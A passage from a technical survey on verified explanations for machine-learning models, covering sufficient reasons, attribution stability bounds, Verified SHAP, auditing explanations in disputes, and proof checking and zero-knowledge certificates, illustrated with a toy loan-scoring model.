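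The paper demonstrates the difference on a small network for breast cancer data with nine features. The ordinary method kept feature 6 because the verifier found a changed decision, and features 7 and 9 because the verifier ran out of time. The new method labelled feature 7 as unknown and left it free, and the verifier then found changed decisions for both 8 and 9. But the reason did not need feature 8, since the ordinary run had proved that it could vary together with features 1 to 5. The larger set, which includes feature 8, is therefore not minimal, even though the formal definition of a verifier-optimal reason requires that the verifier cannot free any more features. The "counterfactual" label is also limited, because the changed decision may depend on unknown features changing as well.

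The following averages are for FaVeX. The rows for the two largest networks describe verifier-optimal reasons and cover only three to ten images each.

| Images | ReLU nodes | Largest change per pixel | Pixels in the reason | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 20 | 0.1 | 71 of 784 | 21 seconds |
| Digits | 100 | 0.2 | 83 of 784 | 48 seconds |
| Digits | about 25,000 | 0.25 | 255 of 784 | 10 minutes |
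| Digits | about 230,000 | 0.25 | 457 of 784 | 74 minutes |
| Photographs | about 230,000 | 0.06 | 733 of 1,024 | 109 minutes |

The two largest networks had also gone through certified training, which makes verification easier. De Palma and colleagues describe them as small compared with those in many real applications.

FAME, by Boumazouza and colleagues, avoids having to choose an order by freeing many pixels at once. It uses linear bounds to calculate how much freeing each pixel could, at worst, shrink the gap between the chosen class and each rival. These reductions add up, so a batch of pixels is safe to free if its total reduction stays within the gap for every rival. FAME frees the pixels with the smallest reductions first and then recomputes the bounds for the pixels that remain. The bounds are quick to compute but loose, so a slower exact verifier may be able to free more pixels.

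On a small convolutional network for digits, FAME followed by VeriX+ gave reasons with 114 pixels in 34 seconds, while VeriX+ alone gave reasons with 160 pixels in 57 seconds. Boumazouza and colleagues say that FAME consistently produces smaller reasons. But on a fully connected network for traffic signs, one of the four they tested, VeriX+ alone gave smaller reasons (313 pixels against 333), although it took six times as long.

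They also ran FAME on ResNet-2B, a deeper network for photographs, where the exact verifier ran out of time or memory. FAME freed an average of 476 of the 1,024 pixels in about 32 minutes. The average reported for the full procedure is lower, at 241 pixels, even though its extra step can only free more, so the two averages probably cover different images. By both averages, more than half of the pixels stayed in the reason, and the team could not prove that these reasons were minimal.

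### Are large reasons useful?

A reason that contains 733 of 1,024 pixels is correct but hard to learn from. De Palma and colleagues call one of their ordinary reasons too large to be meaningful. They argue that the counterfactual pixels are more informative, and in one example these pixels show a change that would turn the digit into another. But the largest network averaged 207 counterfactual pixels for digits and 467 for photographs. The count also depends on the order of the pixels, so it partly reflects the algorithm.

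The objection is weaker for the kind of data in a loan application. The smallest reasons for the additive models contained about four to six features, few enough for an auditor to read. Some networks also learn to output a short reason with each decision. And if a model's decision depends on most of its inputs within the stated domain, a short list of features would be wrong.

### Reasons aimed at one alternative

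Ordinary sufficient reasons guarantee that a decision won't change to any other class, even when only one error would be dangerous. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a stop sign. Mistaking a stop sign for a 60 km/h sign is much worse than mistaking it for a no-passing sign, but the no-passing class may be closer to the decision boundary and so determine the explanation.

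The ViTaX system lets the user name the dangerous class. It ranks the pixels by how strongly they affect that class's output and then finds the longest run of top-ranked pixels that can all change by up to ε without the dangerous class overtaking the original one. Unlike in a sufficient reason, the pixels in the set vary while those outside it stay fixed.

On traffic signs, ViTaX's sets averaged 31 pixels and took 47 seconds to compute, while VeriX's averaged 765 pixels and took about 26 minutes. Wang and colleagues count the smaller size as an advantage because it isolates the sensitive pixels. However, the sizes are not comparable as guarantees, because a smaller set lets more of the image vary in VeriX but less in ViTaX. The check in Wang and colleagues' tests also compares the original class only with the named one, so a certified stop sign could still be classified as a no-passing sign.

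### Anchors and probabilistic reasons

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, who introduced LIME, published a sampling method called Anchors in 2018. It searches for a rule, such as "income above 0.6 and debt below 0.4", under which the model almost always gives the same decision. The method draws random inputs that satisfy the rule and accepts the rule if, with high confidence, the model gives the same decision on more than, say, 95% of such inputs. Anchors only queries the model, so an outside auditor can use it, even on models that no verifier can handle.

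Its guarantee is statistical, so exceptions can remain. Suppose 3% of the lender's applicants live in listed postcodes. A rule that fixes B's actual income and debt then keeps the approval for about 97% of samples and passes the 95% threshold. But B would still lose the loan in a listed postcode, which may be the case the auditor cares about.

Bassan and colleagues measured how often sampling makes a reason look sufficient when it isn't. They replaced each verifier run in their algorithm with 1,000 evenly spaced samples and checked the resulting reasons with the α,β-CROWN verifier. The reasons found by sampling were smaller and took only 5 to 7 seconds, but the verifier confirmed only 31% of them on the CREDIT data and 25% on the home-equity data. The test did not include Anchors, which does not claim full sufficiency.

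Wang and colleagues compared an adapted version of Anchors with VeriX. They replaced the pixels outside each explanation with pixels from images of another class and counted how often the decision did not switch to that class. On traffic signs, it did not switch in 56% of trials for Anchors and 93% for VeriX. VeriX had an advantage because it kept ten times as many pixels fixed. Its score was probably below 100% because the replacement pixels could differ from the originals by more than ε.

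A probabilistic sufficient reason has a similar aim to an anchor, but its definition is exact. The decision must hold with at least a stated probability when the free features follow a stated distribution. For simple models, an auditor can calculate this probability instead of estimating it.

The relaxed definition makes the deletion algorithm unreliable, because fixing another feature can lower the probability. For example, if debt is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1 and half of all applicants have a listed postcode, then for an approved applicant at (0.8, 0.3, 1), the probability of approval with only income fixed is 52.5%. Fixing the listed postcode as well lowers it to 35%.

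Suppose the threshold is 50% and the algorithm tries to free debt first. Income and postcode alone give only 35%, so it keeps debt fixed. It then frees postcode but cannot free income, because debt alone gives 45%. The algorithm reports income and debt, although income alone would have met the threshold.

### Free features with unrealistic values

A proof over the whole domain covers combinations that may never occur, such as a high debt with no income. This makes the guarantee stronger than necessary and can change which features count as relevant. If no applicant can owe more than half their income, and an auditor adds this rule to the domain, any two of A's three features are sufficient. With income and postcode fixed, for example, debt can reach only 0.4, and the score stays at 0.3 or more. Postcode, which was irrelevant over the whole domain, is now relevant.

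The realistic domain is not always the better choice, because a proof over it does not cover applicants whose debt is larger than the domain allows. A proof over the whole domain covers every application the model accepts. A small ε avoids some absurd inputs, but it also excludes a move to a listed postcode.

### Reasons without magnitudes

A sufficient reason does not show how much each feature mattered, or in which direction. For example, an applicant with an income of 1 and no debt, at (1, 0, 0), has the same sufficient reason as A (income and debt) but is much further from a refusal.

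An auditor can recover some of this information from the verifier's bounds. With income and debt fixed, the lowest possible score is 0.1 for A and 0.9 for the other applicant. Freeing one of A's features at a time lowers the score by at most 0.5 for income, 0.5 for debt and 0.3 for postcode. These losses are worst cases over the domain, so unlike SHAP values, they do not add up to the gap between A's score and a baseline applicant's.

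## Stable attributions and proved attribution values

A sufficient reason comes with a proof but no magnitudes, while SHAP gives magnitudes without a proof. Researchers have tried to add guarantees to attributions, and "robust" can mean any of three properties in this work:

- Decision stability means that small changes to the input leave the decision the same.
- Attribution stability means that small changes to the input or the model change the attribution only slightly.
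- Correct computation means that the reported numbers match the method's definition, with no sampling error.

A robustness certificate proves only decision stability. Suppose a lender looks only at income and uses the score

f = 1 + ReLU(100x1 − 50) − ReLU(100x1 − 51)

The score is 1 for incomes up to 0.50, rises to 2 at 0.51 and stays there. It never falls below 1, so the lender approves everyone and each approval has a certificate at any radius. But with a baseline income of 0, income's SHAP value is 0 for an applicant at 0.50 and 1 for an applicant at 0.51, so two nearly identical people get the same decision with very different explanations.

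An attribution can also be stable where the decision is not. Under the original lender's model, an applicant at (0.41, 0.3, 0) loses approval if their income falls to 0.39. With the baseline (0.5, 0.5, 1), that drop lowers the SHAP values for income and debt by only 0.01 each and leaves the value for postcode at 0.4.

Stable attributions can also be computed incorrectly. Software that returned zero for every feature of every applicant would be perfectly stable, but its attributions would almost always be wrong.

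### Early findings of instability

In 2018, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found that small changes to an input could greatly change the explanations from LIME, SHAP and Occlusion (which hides one part of the input at a time). In 2019, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou showed that minor changes to an image could produce substantially different attributions without changing the prediction. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023) start from that result in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* and ask when a guarantee can rule out such changes. They studied methods that remove features, such as SHAP and LIME, because most earlier theory had covered gradient-based methods.

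### Smooth models have stable SHAP values

The income-only lender's SHAP values jump because its score does. Khan, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, turn this connection into a theorem. They define an explainer's astuteness as the probability that it gives similar explanations to similar inputs. If φ(x) is the list of attributions for input x, then

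astuteness = P( ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ ≤ λ‖x − x′‖, given that ‖x − x′‖ ≤ r )

where x and x′ are random inputs from the data, r sets how close two inputs must be to count as similar, and λ sets how much the attributions may differ per unit of distance.

The theorem also needs a measure of the model's smoothness. A model is probabilistically Lipschitz with constant L if

P( |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L‖x − x′‖, given that ‖x − x′‖ ≤ r ) ≥ 1 − α

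so α is the largest share of nearby pairs for which the score may change faster than L allows. For SHAP with absent features set to zero, Khan and colleagues prove that the astuteness is at least 1 − β when λ = 2√d · L. Here d is the number of features, distances are straight-line, and β is at least as large as α.

A SHAP value is a weighted average of the differences between scores with and without the feature. Suppose two applicants are a distance t apart. Setting the same features to zero for both cannot move them further apart, so their scores still differ by at most Lt. Each score difference involves two scores, so it can change by at most 2Lt between the applicants. The weights add up to 1, so the SHAP value also changes by at most 2Lt. If all d features change by that much, the two lists of attributions are 2√d · Lt apart.

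β can exceed α because SHAP scores inputs that may not occur in the data. A model could be smooth on every real application but erratic once some entries are set to zero, and a test on real applications would not reveal this. Astuteness is also a probability over many pairs of inputs, so a value of 0.99 does not show whether the explanation of one disputed decision is among the stable ones. Both problems disappear if L limits the model's rate of change everywhere, since the bound then holds for every pair.

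An astuteness figure means little without its λ, because a larger λ lets more pairs pass. Simpson, Millar and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Lipschitzness and The Stable Rank for Comparing Explanation Models*, propose a normalised version that avoids the arbitrary choice of λ, and prove bounds for LIME, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. Their λ for Integrated Gradients includes a factor equal to the largest distance between two distinct inputs divided by the smallest. If the closest two applicants are 0.001 apart and the furthest are 1 apart, this factor alone is 1,000, and if inputs can be arbitrarily close, there is no finite bound.

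### How the baseline affects stability

Lin and colleagues extend the analysis to other ways of filling in absent features and to changes in the model. They assume that the score changes by at most L per unit of distance everywhere and always lies between −B and B. Conditional SHAP fills in absent features from applicants who match on the known ones. For this method, they also assume that the distribution of the absent features changes by at most M per unit of change in the known ones, measured by total variation distance, which runs from 0 to 1. If the features are independent, M is 0.

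| How SHAP fills in absent features | Largest change in the attributions per unit of input change | Model differences that can affect the attributions |
|---|---|---|
| One baseline, or marginal | 2√d · L | Differences on any input |
| Conditional | 2√d · (L + 2BM) | Differences on realistic inputs |

The extra term for conditional SHAP can be large even when the model is smooth. Suppose everyone in the lender's background data has a debt of 0.3, 90% of those with incomes above 0.6 live in unlisted postcodes, and 90% of those with lower incomes live in listed ones. As an applicant's income passes 0.6, the expected score conditional on income alone jumps from −0.07 to 0.17. For an applicant from an unlisted postcode, this raises income's SHAP value by 0.12 and lowers postcode's by the same amount, although the lender's formula has no jump at 0.6.

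When the model changes, conditional SHAP values are more stable than marginal ones. Two models that agree on every realistic applicant must have the same conditional SHAP values, but their marginal values can differ because marginal SHAP also uses the models' scores on unrealistic combinations of features. If a change to the model moves no score by more than some amount, the list of d SHAP values moves by at most 2√d times that amount. For example, if a provider compressed the lender's model and changed no score by more than 0.001, the three SHAP values would move by a combined distance of at most 0.0035.

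These guarantees are loose, as Lin and colleagues acknowledge. The lender's model has L = √6 and three features, so the distance between two applicants' lists of SHAP values can be at most about 8.5 times the distance between the applicants. Applicants A and B are 0.15 apart, so their lists could be up to 1.27 apart. With the baseline (0.5, 0.5, 1), the lists are (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) and (0.15, 0.3, 0.4), which are only 0.15 apart.

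Dividing A's score by the same L also gives A a certified radius, so a smaller L strengthens both guarantees. In experiments on wine-quality data and handwritten digits, Lin and colleagues found that Shapley attributions changed less under input noise when they trained the networks with more weight decay. Weight decay penalizes large weights, which encourages a smaller L.

A small L does not make every attribution method stable. Suppose a lender's score is the higher of two credit ratings, and two applicants have ratings of (0.51, 0.50) and (0.50, 0.51). LIME with a very narrow kernel attributes the score entirely to the higher rating, so its coefficients switch from (1, 0) to (0, 1). SHAP values with a baseline of (0, 0) change only from (0.26, 0.25) to (0.25, 0.26). The score never changes faster than the ratings do, but its gradient jumps where the two ratings are equal. For gradient-based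 attributions to be stable, the model's gradient must change slowly, which is a stronger condition than a slowly changing score.

### Smoothing over hidden features

Most networks are not smooth enough for these bounds to be useful, so another approach is to build a smoother model. In *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*, Xue, Alur and Wong (2023) study the effect of hiding or revealing features, rather than slightly changing their values. They prove that weaker forms of stability hold if the model's output changes slowly enough as features are hidden or revealed. Their smoothing method, MuS, produces such a model from any classifier and works with any attribution method. They test it on image and language models with LIME, SHAP and other attribution methods, and report non-trivial guarantees.

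Random masking can limit the effect of each feature. Suppose a classifier outputs a probability of approval, and a smoothed version averages this probability over many random masks. Every mask keeps each visible feature with probability 0.25 and hides it otherwise. If an auditor makes one more feature visible, three-quarters of the masks still hide it, so the average can change by at most 0.25.

Suppose an explanation names ten features, and the smoothed probability of approval is 0.9 with only those ten visible. Revealing any one other feature leaves the probability at 0.65 or higher, so the approval stands, but revealing two could lower it below 0.5. Hiding more features at random would extend the guarantee, but each vote would rely on less information, which could make the model less accurate. As with randomized smoothing, the guarantee covers the smoothed model, not the original classifier.

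### Measuring stability and fidelity together

An auditor without a useful bound can still measure stability directly. Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, combine a stability score and a fidelity score into a Trust Score. They tested SHAP and LIME on models that predict malnutrition levels in Madagascar from 83 features. The dataset has only 253 records, and they audited explanations for 30 of them.

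The stability test adds random noise to an input ten times and compares each new explanation with the original. It converts each explanation into shares that add up to 1, measures the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence and subtracts the average from 1, so higher scores mean more stable explanations. On a random forest, SHAP scored 0.902 and LIME 0.700. On XGBoost, another model built from decision trees, SHAP scored 0.978 and LIME 0.658. On a neural network, LIME scored slightly higher, at 0.738 against 0.694 for SHAP.

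These scores mix attribution stability with sampling error. Sampling error would keep LIME and KernelSHAP below 1 even without added noise, but it doesn't affect TreeSHAP, which the team used for the tree models. The highest score, TreeSHAP's 0.978 on XGBoost, may come partly from empty explanations. TreeSHAP returned only zeros for some inputs, and the team added a tiny constant to calculate the divergence, which makes two all-zero explanations count as identical.

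For fidelity, they replace the k features that the explanation ranks highest with their average values and calculate

fidelity = 1 − |f(x) − f(x with the top k features replaced)| / |f(x)|

Fidelity is exactly 1 when replacing the top features has no effect on the output, so a value near 1 is a sign that those features matter little to the model. Ralinirina and colleagues read it as a sign that they matter. LIME's top three features for the neural network scored 0.984, so replacing them changed the output by only about 1.6%.

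On XGBoost, fidelity was about 0.62 whether 3 or 82 features were replaced. The paper concludes that the model is so confident that the measure no longer separates good explanations from bad ones. But the formula also allows a more favourable reading, in which the top three features already account for the whole 38% change.

The Trust Score, the average of stability and fidelity, ranged from 0.640 for LIME on XGBoost to 0.871 for SHAP on a more heavily regularised random forest. An explainer that always returned the same irrelevant features could score a perfect 1, because the fidelity term is reversed. The stability figures are still usable on their own, though the sample was small.

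### How Verified SHAP proves a value

Neither stability bounds nor repeated runs show that a SHAP value is correct. Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026), in *Verified SHAP*, address this with an algorithm called VeriSHAP, which proves lower and upper limits on a neural network's SHAP values and can narrow them until they meet. For one feature, it works as follows:

1. Put every subset of the other features into a single group, called a branch.
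2. Use bound propagation to limit how much adding the feature can change the score, for all subsets in the branch at once.
3. Multiply these limits by the branch's total Shapley weight and add up the results over all branches. The two sums are proven limits on the SHAP value.
4. If the range is too wide, choose a branch and another feature, and split the branch into the subsets that include that feature and those that do not. Then return to step 2.

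This example calculates bounds for applicant A's postcode, using the baseline (0.5, 0.5, 1). The other features have four subsets: none, income alone, debt alone, and both. Switching the postcode flag to A's value adds 0.5 to the score if debt has its baseline value and 0.3 if debt has A's value. The first branch contains all four subsets and has a weight of 1, so postcode's SHAP value lies between 0.3 and 0.5.

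VeriSHAP can then split on debt. The contribution is always 0.5 in the branch without A's debt and always 0.3 in the branch with it. Each branch has a weight of one half, so VeriSHAP can compute the exact SHAP value, 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.4, without examining the four subsets one by one.

Splitting on income instead would not have improved the overall limits, because the contribution would still range from 0.3 to 0.5 in both branches. VeriSHAP therefore estimates which feature the contribution is most sensitive to and splits on that one.

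The weights are easy to calculate even when a branch contains billions of subsets. If a branch specifies s features, of which r must be included and the rest left out, its weight is

1 / [ (s + 1) · C(s, r) ]

where C(s, r) is the number of ways to choose r of the s features. This is the probability that, in a random order, all r included features come before the feature under study and all the excluded ones come after it. The total number of features does not affect it.

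Bound propagation works on continuous ranges, but a feature is either in a subset or not. VeriSHAP therefore lets each unspecified feature take any value between the baseline's and the applicant's. The limits cover extra inputs that SHAP never uses, so they remain valid but may be too wide. On three small datasets, Boetius and colleagues found that these extra inputs widened the limits very little, and that nearly all the excess width came from bound propagation.

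The type of bound propagation also matters. For A's postcode, linear bounds immediately give a range of 0.3 to 0.5, because they account for income having the same effect on the score before and after the switch. Computing interval bounds on the two scores separately would give −0.2 to 1.0. For a linear model, linear bounds give the exact SHAP values without any splitting. A ReLU network consists of linear pieces, so VeriSHAP can stop early once each branch stays within one piece. In the worst case, it still has to split down to individual subsets.

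### How far the proofs reach

Boetius and colleagues compared VeriSHAP with the exact method in the SHAP library, which scores every subset. They explained ten inputs per dataset, with 100 background rows, and stopped after 600 seconds. The table gives median times for six of the datasets. "Within 10%" means every SHAP value is proven to within ±10% of the output being explained.

| Dataset | Subsets | Scoring every subset | VeriSHAP, within 10% | VeriSHAP, within 1% | VeriSHAP, exact |
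|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 2²⁰ | 9 s | 16 s | 19 s | 20 s |
| Mushroom | 2²² | – | 17 s | 20 s | 25 s |
| Auto | 2²⁵ | – | 81 s | 213 s | 316 s |
| Breast cancer | 2³⁰ | – | 49 s | 322 s | – |
| Annealing | 2³⁸ | – | 269 s | – | – |
| Sonar | 2⁶⁰ | – | 13 s | – | – |

VeriSHAP found exact values for up to 2²⁵ subsets, about 34 million. Scoring every subset was faster up to 2²⁰ subsets but ran out of memory beyond that.

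The 13-second result for Sonar has a margin of 0.1 either way, which is wide for 60 features. If they shared an output of 1 equally, each would get about 0.017, and the margin would be too wide to show even whether a feature raised or lowered the score. In a separate run on one Sonar input with a limit of 400 seconds, the margin narrowed to 1.13%. That could be enough to identify the largest contributions, since the order of two features is proven when their ranges do not overlap.

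The method also could not find tight limits for three other datasets, hepatitis C (28 features), lung cancer (56) and online news (58), so the number of features alone does not determine the difficulty. The width of the initial limits is a better predictor. Across the tabular datasets, wider initial limits were associated with far more branches later, so an auditor can tell early whether a run is likely to succeed.

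Most of the networks were small. The one for German credit had a single hidden layer of 8 nodes, and those for Auto and Sonar had two layers of 32. On the Mushroom data, Boetius and colleagues also tried networks with up to 32,768 hidden nodes, using a single baseline, and the run time grew only linearly with the number of parameters. They suggest that these networks probably have similar, simple decision boundaries, so the result may not carry over to harder tasks.

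VeriSHAP also computed exact SHAP values for a network that classifies handwritten digits. The features were 64 blocks of pixels in an image of a 2, and the values measured how much each block contributed to the network's score for the digit 4. There are 2⁶⁴ subsets of blocks, more than 10¹⁹, but the algorithm finished in 34 seconds. Replacing absent blocks with zeros gave the same score for many subsets, so the algorithm could settle large branches at once.

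A single run of a sampling method is much faster than VeriSHAP, but it does not show how far off the answer might be. On the Auto data, 100 repeats of KernelSHAP at the largest sample size that fitted in memory took 351 seconds, slightly longer than VeriSHAP took to find the exact values. With the exact values, researchers can also test sampling methods on larger problems than before. LeverageSHAP had smaller errors than KernelSHAP on these neural networks, as it had on smaller problems.

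### Exact answers to the wrong question

A proof of a SHAP value assumes a particular baseline. Hwang and colleagues found that redrawing the background rows can change which feature ranks first. When that happens, VeriSHAP could in principle prove the values for each draw, but the rankings would still disagree. Boetius and colleagues acknowledge the existing criticisms of SHAP and say they aim to compute its values exactly, not to defend its foundations.

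A proof can also make a misleading baseline seem more credible. With the baseline (0.5, 0.5, 0), VeriSHAP could prove that postcode's SHAP value for applicant B is exactly 0, and the value is the same for every applicant from an unlisted postcode. This value is stable and correct, yet B would lose the loan by moving to a listed postcode.

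## Whether an outsider can check the evidence

VeriSHAP needs the model's weights, so people can rely on its proofs only if they have the weights or trust whoever ran it. An auditor investigating a complaint may have neither. Providers can produce misleading attributions without changing their decisions on real applicants, so the auditor needs a way to check whatever the provider supplies.

### The argument against explanations in disputes

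Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that methods like LIME and SHAP cannot serve people who want to contest a decision. Their argument runs as follows:

1. The two sides want different things. A developer who is debugging a model wants to know how it works, but a bank that has refused a loan wants an explanation that the applicant cannot use against it.
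2. An explanation helps people trust, contest or reverse a decision only if it is correct.
3. A complicated model has no single true reason for a decision. Each method measures something different, and nothing about the model makes one method the right one.
4. The provider can therefore choose among many defensible explanations by choosing the method, its settings, the reference data and the model itself.
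5. An examiner has to query the model to check an explanation against it. But an examiner who can do that can test the model for discrimination directly and ignore the explanation.

Their experiments show how much choice a provider has over which explanation to give. On the German credit data, each applicant had more than 100 different counterfactual explanations. On diabetes data, a linear regression and a random forest agreed on 94% of predictions, but the two models' SHAP values could differ even for a patient who got the same prediction from both. A provider could train both models and deploy the one with the more convenient explanations.

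A regulator could remove some of this choice by fixing the method, settings and baseline in advance. Bordt and colleagues accept that some methods are clearly unreasonable and that good default settings sometimes exist. But they think the right reference data for a problem like lending is unclear, and the provider would still choose the model.

Even when a decision has no single true reason, many statements about it are either true or false. A verifier can prove that applicant A's income and debt guarantee approval in any postcode, and one query can confirm that applicant B would lose the loan in a listed postcode. The provider can still choose which true statements to disclose, but a false one would fail the check. The argument is therefore strongest against attributions, which depend on a baseline or kernel width that the provider selects.

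Bordt and colleagues limit their criticism to explanations used in disputes, and they expect explanations to remain useful for debugging and scientific discovery. They do not claim that queries can settle every legal question.

### Checking explanations without choosing the queries

A rejected applicant usually sees one decision and one explanation. Applicants could pool theirs, perhaps through a campaign group, and look for contradictions. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) calculates how much data this would take.

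They define a local explanation of an input x as a region R around x and a simple classifier g that is meant to match the model's decisions inside R. Anchors fits this definition directly: R is a box of feature values, and g gives every input in the box the same decision. LIME and gradient-based methods fit it less directly, with a linear classifier in a small neighbourhood. The local loss measures how often the explanation is wrong:

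local loss at x = P( g(x′) ≠ decision of f at x′, given that x′ is in R )

where x′ is a random member of the population. Suppose the lender tells A that it approves people with incomes above 0.7. If 100 people in a pool of 1,000 have such incomes and the lender refused 15 of them, the estimated local loss is 0.15.

The auditor chooses a threshold γ and estimates the share of people whose explanations have a local loss of at least γ. The auditor sees the decision and explanation for each person in a random sample of n people, but cannot submit new applications. The difficulty of the estimate depends on the locality λ, the share of the population in the smallest region that the explainer uses.

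The lower bound says that the auditor can fail when

n ≤ c₀ / ( ε · λ^(1 − c₁ε) )

where c₀ and c₁ are constants and ε is the larger of two tolerances, one for the threshold and one for the estimated share. For any auditing method, there is then a model and an explainer with locality λ for which the estimate is wrong with a probability of at least one third. The theorem assumes tolerances below 1/48, a threshold below 1/3 and a small λ, along with mild conditions on the population. When ε is small, the amount of data required grows almost in proportion to 1/λ.

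The auditor needs this much data because testing an explanation requires other people in its region. If each region holds one person in a million, a sample of 1,000 will rarely include anyone else from A's region. The proof also rules out combining weak evidence from many regions, by constructing models for which a handful of people from a region reveal nothing about whether the region's explanation is accurate.

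Larger regions make the audit possible. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg describe an auditor who splits the sample in two and uses one half to test the explanations given to the other. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, this takes about

1/ε₂² + 1/(λγ²ε₁²)

people, where ε₁ is the relative tolerance on the threshold and ε₂ is the tolerance on the estimated share. The sample size again grows with 1/λ. It can be large even for generous regions: if λ is 0.01, and γ and ε₁ are both 0.1, the second term is a million.

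Regions tend to contain very few applicants when there are many features. A region that covers half of all applicants on each of three independent features contains an eighth of them. With 30 such features, it contains fewer than one applicant in a billion.

An explainer cannot always avoid this by choosing larger regions. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct a population on three concentric spheres, where the model gives the middle sphere one decision and the other two the opposite one. Each explanation they consider is a linear classifier applied within a ball. If the ball is large, the classifier's flat boundary cannot follow the curve of the spheres. For a person on the outer sphere, either the local loss is at least 1/6 or the ball contains at most 3^(1−d) of the population, where d is the number of features. For 30 features, that limit is about one person in 69 trillion. At that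 locality, the constants in their lower-bound proof imply that an auditor with tolerances of 0.01 could still fail after seeing 2 billion people.

These results do not cover SHAP, which specifies neither a region nor a simple classifier to compare with the model. They also do not apply to an auditor with access to the model, who can submit as many applications as needed inside A's region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that auditing explanations in complex settings will require a third party with such access. Even then, a low local loss would not be enough reason to trust a provider, because an accurate explanation can still be misleading.

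### Using explanations to save queries

Explanations can sometimes shorten an audit, although an auditor with query access could ignore them, as Bordt and colleagues recommend. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) studies an auditor who wants to know whether a model is sensitive to one feature, such as postcode. The model is sensitive if two inputs that differ only in that feature receive different decisions. The provider answers each query with a decision and an explanation, and the analysis assumes that both are truthful.

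Without explanations, the auditor can test random pairs of inputs. If 1% of pairs receive different decisions, testing about 300 gives a 95% chance of finding one. For a linear classifier, a single query is enough to tell whether the model uses postcode, if the provider returns the nearest input with a different decision. The difference between the two inputs is proportional to the model's weights, so postcode stays the same only if its weight is zero.

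Other explanations help less. For linear classifiers, Yadav and colleagues prove that anchors save no queries in the worst case, although typical anchors saved many in their experiments. For decision trees, an auditor who sees the path behind each decision may need as many queries as the tree has nodes, but usually needs far fewer.

The single-query audit would not work on the original lender, whose model is not linear. The nearest refusal to A, (0.6, 0.5, 0), has the same postcode flag as A, yet changing the postcode flag can reverse B's approval.

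It also fails if the provider lies. A lender might use the linear score x1 − x2 − 0.3x3 − 0.1, treating the postcode flag as a continuous number. The nearest refusal to A is then about (0.61, 0.49, 0.06), at a distance of 0.277. A dishonest lender could instead return (0.6, 0.5, 0), which is 0.283 away and hides the role of postcode. The auditor could query this application and confirm the refusal, but would have to search for a closer one to expose the lie. So when the provider is honest, the savings are a good reply to the claim that explanations are redundant, but in a dispute they are a weaker one.

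### Rechecking a certificate

A robustness certificate is either true or false, so it leaves the provider less room for interpretation than a local explanation does. An outsider who can query the model can refute a false certificate by finding a single counterexample. They need the model's weights to confirm a true one, and can then run their own verifier.

The outsider also has to know that the certified model is the deployed one. A lender could hand over the weights of a fair model and make its decisions with another. The outsider could submit test applications to both and compare the scores, but a deployed model that differs only by declining people within a very narrow band of incomes would probably pass.

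The provider may also choose a convenient perturbation set. A certificate for B that covers errors of 0.05 in income is valid, but it does not cover changes to B's postcode. An auditor can at least read the perturbation set in the claim and ask for a different one.

Verifiers sometimes certify false claims, so an auditor may want to check their results. A counterexample is easy to check by running the model on it. Some verifiers now also output a proof when they find that no counterexample exists, and a simpler program can check that proof.

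*Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, 2025) presents a common format for proofs from branch-and-bound verifiers. Each proof records how the verifier divided the problem into cases, according to which ReLU nodes are on or off. A checker confirms that the cases cover every possibility and that none contains a counterexample.

A proof that A keeps the loan in any postcode needs only two cases. With A's income and debt fixed, the second node is off when the flag is at most 0.7, and the score is 0.4. When the flag is above 0.7, the node is on and the score is 1.1 − x3, which is never below 0.1. Both cases use only linear formulas, so a short program can check them.

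Duong and colleagues' checker has about 800 lines of code, whereas verifiers like α,β-CROWN have around 20,000. They tested it on 400 problems and 16 networks, the largest with millions of parameters. The checker still relies on a commercial solver for the linear problems, and it needs the network's weights, which the proof file leaves out.

*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) describes a checker for proofs produced by the Marabou verifier. The checker is written in Imandra, a language in which developers can also prove that the checker itself is sound.

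Proofs can be very large. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) explains that there may be no method for writing a short proof of every true claim, and that finding one would settle a major open problem in computer science. According to *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025), producing proofs also uses a lot of memory and can force a verifier to turn off some of its optimisations. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) reports an algorithm that shrinks proofs by 37% to 82% on average and reduces checking time by 30% to 88%.

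### Proofs about a secret model

Providers often refuse to share a model's weights, because the weights are trade secrets or could reveal training data. Two cryptographic tools let an outsider check a claim about the model without seeing its weights. A commitment is a short string that the provider computes from the weights and publishes. It reveals nothing about the weights, but the provider cannot later find different weights that match it. A zero-knowledge proof then shows that the committed weights satisfy a stated claim, without revealing anything else about them.

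*FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) uses these tools to give each customer a fairness certificate. The certificate is a radius within which the customer's non-sensitive features can change without changing the decision, whatever the values of sensitive features such as sex. FairProof finds a certified radius for each possible combination of sensitive values and reports the smallest.

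Suppose the lender treats postcode as sensitive. A's income and debt can move by an ℓ2 distance of up to 0.283 before the lender refuses A when the postcode flag is 0, but by only about 0.045 when it is 1, so A's certificate is 0.045. B's certificate is 0, because the lender would refuse B in a listed postcode even if nothing else changed.

FairProof's main weakness is that it scales poorly. Before deployment, it enumerates the combinations of on and off nodes, and their number grows exponentially with the size of the network. Its test networks had at most ten hidden nodes. FairProof also reveals how many boundaries between the model's linear pieces its search examined.

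*Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) presents PANDA, a system that handles much larger networks. The provider computes linear bounds on the model's output as usual, then proves only that the results are correct, which takes less work than repeating the whole search inside the cryptographic proof.

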